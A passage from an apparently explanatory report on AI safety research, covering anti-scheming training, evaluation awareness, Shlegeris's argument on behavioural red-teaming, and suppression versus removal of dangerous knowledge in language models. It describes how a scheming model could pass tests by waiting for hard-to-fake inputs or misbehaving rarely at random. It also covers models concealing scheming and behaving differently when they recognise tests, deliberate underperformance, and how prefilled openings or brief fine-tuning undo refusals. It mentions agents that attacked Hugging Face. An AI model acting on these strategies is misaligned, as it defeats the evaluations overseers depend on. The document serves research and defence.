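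Anthropic's better results may partly reflect differences in training. When Dubiński's team trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when its training data included reasoning. Both changes make training more like RL, but the team did not test RL. For high-stakes failures, even a much weaker trigger is a problem, because attackers can also write prompts.

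### OpenAI and Apollo's anti-scheming test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They found covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information, in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained two OpenAI models to reason about a written set of principles before acting, hoping the models would apply the principles rather than just avoid getting caught.

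According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, covert actions fell after training from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction on tests that differed from the training tasks. But some serious failures remained, and the models often became more aware that they were being tested.

The researchers therefore tested whether awareness was affecting the result, and found that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test. Recognition could therefore have caused part of the reduction. In a passage in eWeek's *AI Might 'Scheme' Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*, they distinguish removing scheming from teaching a model to conceal it, and warn that both "look the same from the outside".

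A simple calculation shows how much awareness would have to change to explain everything. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and does so at a fixed rate *c* when it doesn't. If it recognises a share *a* of tests, its overall rate is

$$(1-a)\,c.$$

If o3 recognised 20% of tests before training, *c* would have to be about 16% to give an overall rate of 13%. For recognition alone to lower that rate to 0.4%, o3 would have to recognise about 97.5% of tests after training. Unless it came to recognise almost every test, some of the improvement must have come from better behaviour on tests it didn't recognise. But this reasoning requires a reliable measure of recognition, and a model's output doesn't always show when it thinks it is being tested.

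Penalising a model for what it writes in its visible reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative about why the model acts as it does.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness has become a practical problem for the companies that test frontier models. Claude Sonnet 5 states significantly more often than earlier models that it is being tested, according to Anthropic's June 2026 system card. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of another frontier model because such statements were too frequent for it to trust the results.

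Models may often detect a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues looked for an internal signal of this detection in six open models. They compared activations on prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used the average difference to measure how test-like any other prompt appeared to the model. At the best layer, this measure ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real conversation over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

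Depending on the model, only 0.17% to 6.1% of answers to test prompts showed even weak signs of awareness of being tested. The internal measure only weakly predicted which answers these were, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. But when the team pushed activations towards the test-like side, three of the four models they tried talked more about being tested. The signal can therefore influence what a model says, even though it usually doesn't show up in the model's answers. The study did not measure whether the signal also affects harmful behaviour.

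Telling a model that a situation is real may not help much either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model organism trained to produce a marker, without explaining why, when it detects a test. The marker almost disappeared when the model was told in the system prompt that the situation was not an evaluation. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can evaluate a deployed model too.

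Researchers can instead try to suppress the internal signal and see whether behaviour gets worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of third-party notes on the model's system card. Suppression made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Its rates of misbehaviour stayed below those of two earlier Claude models whose awareness had not been suppressed. This is moderately reassuring, but changing activations can have side effects, and the increased cooperation with misuse might partly reflect a general weakening of refusals.

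### How much can good behaviour prove?

In Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, Buck Shlegeris argues that searching for bad behaviour may reveal a schemer but can't provide strong evidence that a model isn't one. He measures the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how much more likely the result would be if the model were not scheming:

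$$\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not scheming})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{scheming})}$$

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. A test that passes 90% of innocent models and 5% of schemers has a Bayes factor of 18, so a pass lowers that probability to about 1.4%. Shlegeris thinks real tests might achieve a factor of 2 but would struggle to reach 10. With a factor of 2, a pass lowers the probability only to 11%.

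He thinks a capable schemer would have easy ways to pass. It could wait for an input that testers would find very hard to fake, such as at least a million tokens (word-pieces) of realistic work from inside an AI company, including research papers and software that appeared after its training. This is a more practical trigger than the factors of RSA-2048. The schemer could also misbehave at random on a tiny share of inputs, like Hubinger's model that can't tell tests from use. Random misbehavior fails if the model gets only a few chances to cause a catastrophe, because it would probably behave well on all of them.

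Searching harder for failures may not reveal whether a model is scheming, because a strong enough attacker can make almost any current model behave badly. Latent adversarial training has the same problem because it makes large changes to a model's internal activations, and nobody knows how a model that isn't scheming should respond to them.

Adversarial training makes a clean test even less informative. Suppose that before this training, 90% of innocent models and 50% of schemers would pass a test, so a pass has a Bayes factor of 1.8 in favor of innocence. If developers then train on similar inputs until 99% of both groups pass, the factor falls to 1 and a pass no longer helps tell them apart. Shlegeris adds that companies have an incentive to do this because it makes their models look safer. Results from before the training would be more informative, provided the developers keep them and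 don't explain them away.

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI strategy, replied that he would expect more evidence of scheming if it existed. If weak schemers cooperate to avoid detection, developers can use their labour to build better tests for the next generation of models. A later model would then have to defeat, on its first attempt, a system that earlier models had spent a long time designing. This argument depends on the earlier models working honestly on the tests. That seems plausible if they are too weak to sabotage the work unnoticed, but it is hard to confirm.

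Another response is to measure the abilities that hiding requires. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) sketch how a developer could argue that a model cannot scheme, that it could not do serious harm if it did, or that safeguards would stop it. A model that can't recognise tests or keep to a plan is unlikely to follow Shlegeris's strategies reliably. Shlegeris, a co-author of the paper, also considers arguments based on a model's inability or on outside safeguards stronger than those based on a record of good behaviour.

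Arguments that a model lacks the skill to scheme hold only temporarily, because the relevant skills improve as models do. The models in *Sleeper Agents* made up numbers and got sums wrong when they reasoned about whether to reveal their goals, but Hubinger already described later models as better at this in the AXRP interview. A scheming model might also deliberately underperform on tests of its skills. And a lack of strategic ability wouldn't rule out a trigger like the one Dubiński's team found, since a model can learn to misbehave when a prompt involves a fishing trip without planning anything.

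Motives are harder to measure than skills. After *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger's colleagues asked a model whether it was deceptively aligned and compared its activations for "yes" and "no". The difference predicted very well when the model was about to misbehave. Hubinger warns that the result may not carry over to natural deception, because the way researchers insert a behaviour can affect how the model represents it. Redwood argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that even a reliable internal signal might not persuade anyone outside the AI company.

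Behavioural tests can still be useful if they compare the right situations. Standard safety benchmarks gave little reason to reject the model that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues trained, but running the same task with and without the monitoring file immediately exposed the difference in its behaviour. The researchers could make that comparison because they knew which cue the model was using.

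## Does suppressing an output remove the knowledge behind it?

Even if training stopped a harmful output on every input, including those with hidden triggers, the model might still have the knowledge or skill needed to produce it. Suppression makes the output unlikely but leaves that knowledge or skill in place, whereas after removal the model would have to learn it again. The difference matters most when someone other than the developer can retrain the model, because restoring a suppressed output may take very little training.

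A model that never gives a dangerous answer may lack knowledge of the facts, the skill to combine them into something that works, or the tendency to answer. If it lacks only the tendency, it could answer but refuses. In all three cases, it scores zero on a test that counts harmful answers.

### Why training can stop at the refusal

RL scores only outputs, so a model that knows the answer to a dangerous question but refuses to give it earns the same reward as a model that writes the same refusal without knowing the answer. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model compares output probabilities, so it doesn't separate the two on that question either. But much of the biology behind a dangerous answer also helps with harmless questions. A model that had lost that knowledge would answer those questions differently from the original, and probably worse, so the penalty favours the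 model that still has it.

In a simplified picture of refusal, the model recognises the question as dangerous, has the answer available, and then refuses instead of giving it. Training can earn the full reward by changing only the last step. Experiments support parts of this picture. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations slightly later cluster by whether the model refuses. The two don't always coincide, and pushing activations along the harmfulness direction and along the refusal direction had opposite effects in a task designed to tell them apart. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of harm, read at certain marker tokens, become clearer the further a model gets into a harmful response, so a model can represent its response as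 harmful and still continue writing it.

RL also tends to make small changes. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, at similar performance on a new task, RL preserved earlier abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning did. Among the many solutions to a task, RL tends towards those whose outputs stay closest to the original model's. This bias helps when the earlier abilities are useful, but it would presumably preserve dangerous ones too.

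The changes to the parameters are limited too. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) found that RL left more than 70% of a model's weights at their initial values, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed most of them. Unchanged weights don't prove that knowledge survived, since altering a few important weights could disable a lot of it. To find out whether it survived, researchers have to examine the model's internals or try to recover the knowledge.

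### A thin layer over intact abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one. Afterwards it seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*. But when the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought the ability back. Jain and colleagues call such a change a "wrapper", meaning a small transformation on top of an ability that is still there.

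They then used models that write simple children's stories. After training a model to write stories with plot twists, they fine-tuned it to stop, and finally trained it to write twists again. For comparison, they taught twists to a control model that had never seen a story with one. The table gives the share of stories containing a twist during this last stage, for one of the six versions of the experiment:

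| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

At the start, the models would have scored as equally free of twists on a test of their outputs. Thirty steps of training revealed a difference between the models that had once written twists and the others. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so the samples were probably tiny, but the training loss showed the same pattern, falling much faster in the models that had once written twists.

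In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how preference training makes a language model less toxic. They trained GPT2-medium on about 24,600 pairs of continuations to favour the non-toxic one in each pair while staying close to the original model. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

Before this training, Lee and colleagues had found units inside the model that make insults and swear words more likely when they are active. Subtracting the contribution of one unit cut the toxicity score to 0.305, which is good evidence that these units contribute to toxic output. Preference training left them essentially unchanged. It made tiny shifts across many layers, which together kept the activations away from the region that switches the units on. When the team then made seven of the model's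 roughly 98,000 units easier to activate, toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before preference training.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were so small and widely spread because of the penalty on divergence. Because their model was small and swearing takes no specialised knowledge, the experiment is better evidence about a suppressed tendency than about dangerous expertise.

### The first few words

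In chat models, much of the suppression happens at the beginning of the response. The probability of a harmful answer can be split into two factors:

$$P(\text{harmful answer})=P(\text{harmful opening})\times P(\text{harmful continuation}\mid\text{harmful opening})$$

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly makes a model less likely to start a harmful answer. They compared the probabilities that Llama 2 and Gemma models, with and without safety training, assigned to each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. When given enough of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models continued it more than half the time.

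Suppose training cuts the chance of a harmful opening to 1 in 10,000 but leaves the chance of a harmful continuation at 60%. The model then gives a harmful answer only 0.006% of the time, but anything that gets it past that opening raises the rate to 60%.

A few opening words can also make an unsafe model look safe. Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with an apology and a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%.

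RL gives little incentive to change how the model behaves after its opening words, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful continuation for the judge to score. Supervised examples have the same gap because people don't naturally write answers that start harmfully and then refuse. Qi and colleagues wrote such examples deliberately, and training on them made the model more robust to several attacks.

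*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that suppressed harmful words about three times as strongly as the standard form, including far into the response. This should help against anyone who can only send prompts. But the result measures only how unlikely the harmful words became, and the knowledge behind them could still be intact.

A very small amount of further training can undo ordinary safety training. In one test by Qi and colleagues, a few training steps raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

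### The safety gap in larger models

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, has measured how much ability larger models' refusals conceal. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge and compliance separately. To test knowledge, they used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that are mostly harmless in themselves but overlap with what someone would need to know to build a weapon or attack a computer system. They counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal couldn't hide its knowledge. To test compliance, they asked 1,111 openly dangerous questions about biology, chemistry and hacking.

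On the biology questions, the accuracy of Llama 3 models rose with size, from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with dangerous biology requests from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%.

Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy by its compliance. At 85% accuracy, raising compliance from 5% to 95% would raise this estimate from 0.04 to 0.81. At 55% accuracy, the same change would raise it from 0.03 to 0.52. The unrestricted versions therefore become more dangerous with size, while the safeguarded versions look about equally safe. A developer who tests only the safeguarded version would see almost none of this increase in danger. The same pattern appeared in Qwen 2.5 models.

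The team acknowledges that the product is a rough proxy. It overstates the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in WMDP. Answering a multiple-choice question also takes less skill than carrying out a plan. And some ways of removing safeguards damage the model. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though another method had little effect.

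The gap matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their parameters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, thousands of versions with the guardrails deliberately removed are available on Hugging Face. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarially retraining it before release to see what it would do.

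Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. One approach is a form of adversarial training in which the simulated attacker changes the model's weights instead of its input. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that two leading defences against retraining remain brittle. This training has the same coverage problem as adversarial training on inputs, because the simulated attacker covers only some of the ways to alter a model.

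### How to test for removal

If a model regains an ability after 100 training steps, we can't tell from that number alone whether the ability was hidden or the model simply learned quickly. The developer needs to compare the cost of recovery with the cost of teaching the same thing to a model that never had it:

$$r=\frac{\text{cost of recovering the ability}}{\text{cost of teaching it from scratch}}$$

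An *r* near 1 suggests removal, and an *r* near 0 suggests suppression. In the story experiment, the model whose twists had been trained away passed 50% within 30 steps, while the control was still at 44% after 300, so *r* was below 0.1. By 3,000 steps the two models were about level, so testing only at the end would have missed the difference.

A good control is expensive because it requires pretraining a second model without the knowledge. The ratio *r* can also mislead if a defence makes retraining harder without removing anything. Some researchers pursue this deliberately. *DETER* (2026) describes suppressing a domain repeatedly during pretraining in the hope of making the model harder to retrain than one that never saw the material. For an open-weight model, making the knowledge harder to recover is valuable whether or not it is gone, but then *r* can't distinguish removing the knowledge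 from making retraining harder.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to do without a separately pretrained control. They start from a strict definition. Let *Y* be the answer to a question that nobody could guess from other facts, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let *U*(θ) be the model's weights after an attempt to remove the answer. The attempt has fully succeeded if

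$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0,$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the weights should look the same whichever year is correct.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it by trying to recover the facts. They apply the removal method to 785 facts, retrain the model on 628 of them, and test it on the other 157. Learning one fact doesn't reveal another, so the retraining can't teach the model the 157. If the model gets those right again, they must still have been in the weights.

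To check the test, the researchers built a model whose facts they knew were only hidden. They taught it random birthdays using one half of its layers, then trained the other half to hide some of them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on the other birthdays brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss facts if each one were hidden in a different place. It also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which can't be divided into unrelated pieces.

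### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning is further training that aims to delete particular knowledge from a trained model. Deeb and Roger tested three methods on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and other text well. RMU disrupts the activations that dangerous text produces and preserves those that other text produces. The third method trains the model on wrong answers.

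For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method. That slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 70%, 88% of that is about 62%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score. Most of the knowledge had still survived. Much of the "forgotten" material also remained recoverable after stronger unlearning with RMU, even at a setting that cut accuracy on unrelated questions to 25%.

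Unlearning looked more effective on facts the team had taught the model shortly beforehand. Recovery was below 35% for two of the three methods, which may be close to guessing. Developers who test unlearning on recently taught facts could badly overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining.

Unlearning still had this weakness in 2026. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B models treated with RMU and a variant of it regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy after modest retraining. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had wrecked their general behaviour, so a developer who looked only at the recovery figure could mistake them for secure.

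*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why retraining can undo unlearning. Existing methods mostly change the dominant patterns in a model's activations, and retraining easily reverses those changes. The paper's method also changes weaker patterns, which retraining mostly does not affect. This is promising, but a defence designed around known ways of retraining needs testing by people trying to find new ones.

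Unlearning needs only a short additional training run. Distillation takes much more compute but seems to remove more of the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), a new model with random weights learns to imitate the outputs of a model that has already gone through unlearning. Because the new model inherits none of the old model's weights, it has no obvious way to acquire knowledge that never appears in the old model's outputs. The new model can match one trained only on harmless data, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

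Training the new model takes as many steps as the original pretraining, so the developer pays for something like a second pretraining run. But nobody has to find every dangerous document, because the new model can train on the original texts with the old model's outputs as the target. The weakness is that the new model can learn any dangerous knowledge those outputs still reveal. The experiments were also small, with models of up to 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of attempted recovery.

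### Never teaching it

Instead of removing knowledge from a trained model, a developer can filter it out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. A keyword filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, and more than 90% of documents passed without being flagged. A small classifier could then be used to select which flagged documents to discard. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

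O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated ability in the filtered models. The models scored at chance on questions about biological threats when the possible answers weren't shown side by side. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles did nothing to restore the filtered models' knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the activations produced by harmful text. This is what we would expect if filtering had prevented the models from learning the material and circuit breaking had only suppressed what they had learned.

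After filtering, an attacker has to train the model on the missing knowledge, but this takes far less compute than pretraining a model from scratch. The 300 million tokens were about 1/1,800 of the pretraining data, and the retraining took 17 hours on two GPUs. Someone with the right texts and a larger budget could train the model further.

An attacker may not have to retrain the model, because the model can use information given to it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The models trained on filtered data answered well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the team both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The added risk may be modest when the information is easy to find, since a person could look it up without the model. It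 would be more serious if the model could do something with the passage that the person couldn't.

Filtering also leaves most of biology in place, so a capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the rest. We can't infer from these 6.9-billion-parameter models how far a frontier model would get, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered version scored 50% on the biology questions. Deeb and Roger's test doesn't help much either, since it covers only facts that can't be worked out from others.

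It is still unclear whether filtering works better or worse at larger scale. *DETER* and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) both cite experiments by Rathi and Radford, who filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Among models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger ones. Filtering tokens also discards less useful text, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. Evo 2, for example, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

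Developers of commercial language models may filter training data for other reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal data, and leaves filtering for individual harms to future work. Developers also have to choose which topics to filter before pretraining, so if they recognise a danger later, they must either retrain the model or rely on suppression.

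### Keeping it in a removable part

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but confines it to parameters that the developer can delete. In gradient routing, updates from flagged text go mainly into a designated part of the network, so deleting that part should remove the knowledge. The developer could keep the full model for trusted users and release the reduced one to everyone else. Filtering would require training two models to do the same.

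*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a refined version of gradient routing by removing biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. For the same amount of biology forgotten, the model lost less other knowledge than with earlier versions. The original version trained so inefficiently that its final loss only matched what a lightly filtered model reached 20% of the way through training. The largest model tested had 254 million parameters, far too few to tell whether the knowledge would stay confined in a frontier model. A model without the deleted part could presumably still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, as O'Brien's filtered models did.

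### When suppression may be enough

Deeb and Roger concede that safety doesn't strictly require removing knowledge, since making it hard enough to reach could also work. They prefer removal as a goal because researchers have repeatedly overestimated how well models resist jailbreaks.

The case for suppression is strongest when users can't change the weights. The developer of a closed model can screen inputs and outputs, monitor activations and close suspicious accounts. An attacker without access to the weights can't run the six training steps that would undo the refusals. The developer could also combine suppression with filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it is working for a trusted user. This would put to use the model's ability to use information it reads, which is a weakness when the weights are open.

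Keeping a model's weights closed doesn't fully prevent fine-tuning from undoing suppression. Some providers let customers fine-tune their models, and attackers can design training data to get past the provider's checks, as *TamperBench* (2026) notes. Stolen weights would be as vulnerable as published ones. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident. Developers who rely on suppression therefore need to repeat their safety tests whenever they or their customers train the model further.

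Another argument against removing dangerous knowledge is that a model needs it to recognise danger. A model that has never learned how a weapon is made might help with an innocent-looking step because it can't tell that the step contributes to a weapon. For a closed model, the developer could put that knowledge in a separate monitor that users can't query. This wouldn't protect an open-weight model, because anyone running it can switch the monitor off.

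Defenders need dangerous knowledge too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents. A critic in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, so releasing dangerous abilities to everyone may still favour attackers.

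For failures of intent, training should target a model's tendency to misuse its skills rather than the skills themselves. A model with the same skills as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but no tendency to use them on outsiders, would not have caused the incident. Removing those skills would have ruined the model for legitimate security work, and planning, persuasion and programming are even harder to give up. Filtering training data doesn't help much with tendencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

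But training can also suppress a tendency without removing it, as the persistence of planted triggers showed. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tries to confine such tendencies to a removable part of the model. The researchers freeze a pretrained model, attach small trainable modules called adapters, and direct unintended behaviour during RL into an adapter that they later delete. The monitors that flag this behaviour have systematic blind spots, so the method is useful only if the adapter also absorbs cases that the monitors miss. Earlier RL experiments with gradient routing used a network of 273,000 parameters in a 5-by-5 grid world, whereas these used models of up to 8 billion parameters. Because the pretrained model stays frozen, deleting the adapter can remove only what the model learned during RL, and any harmful tendency from pretraining would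 remain.
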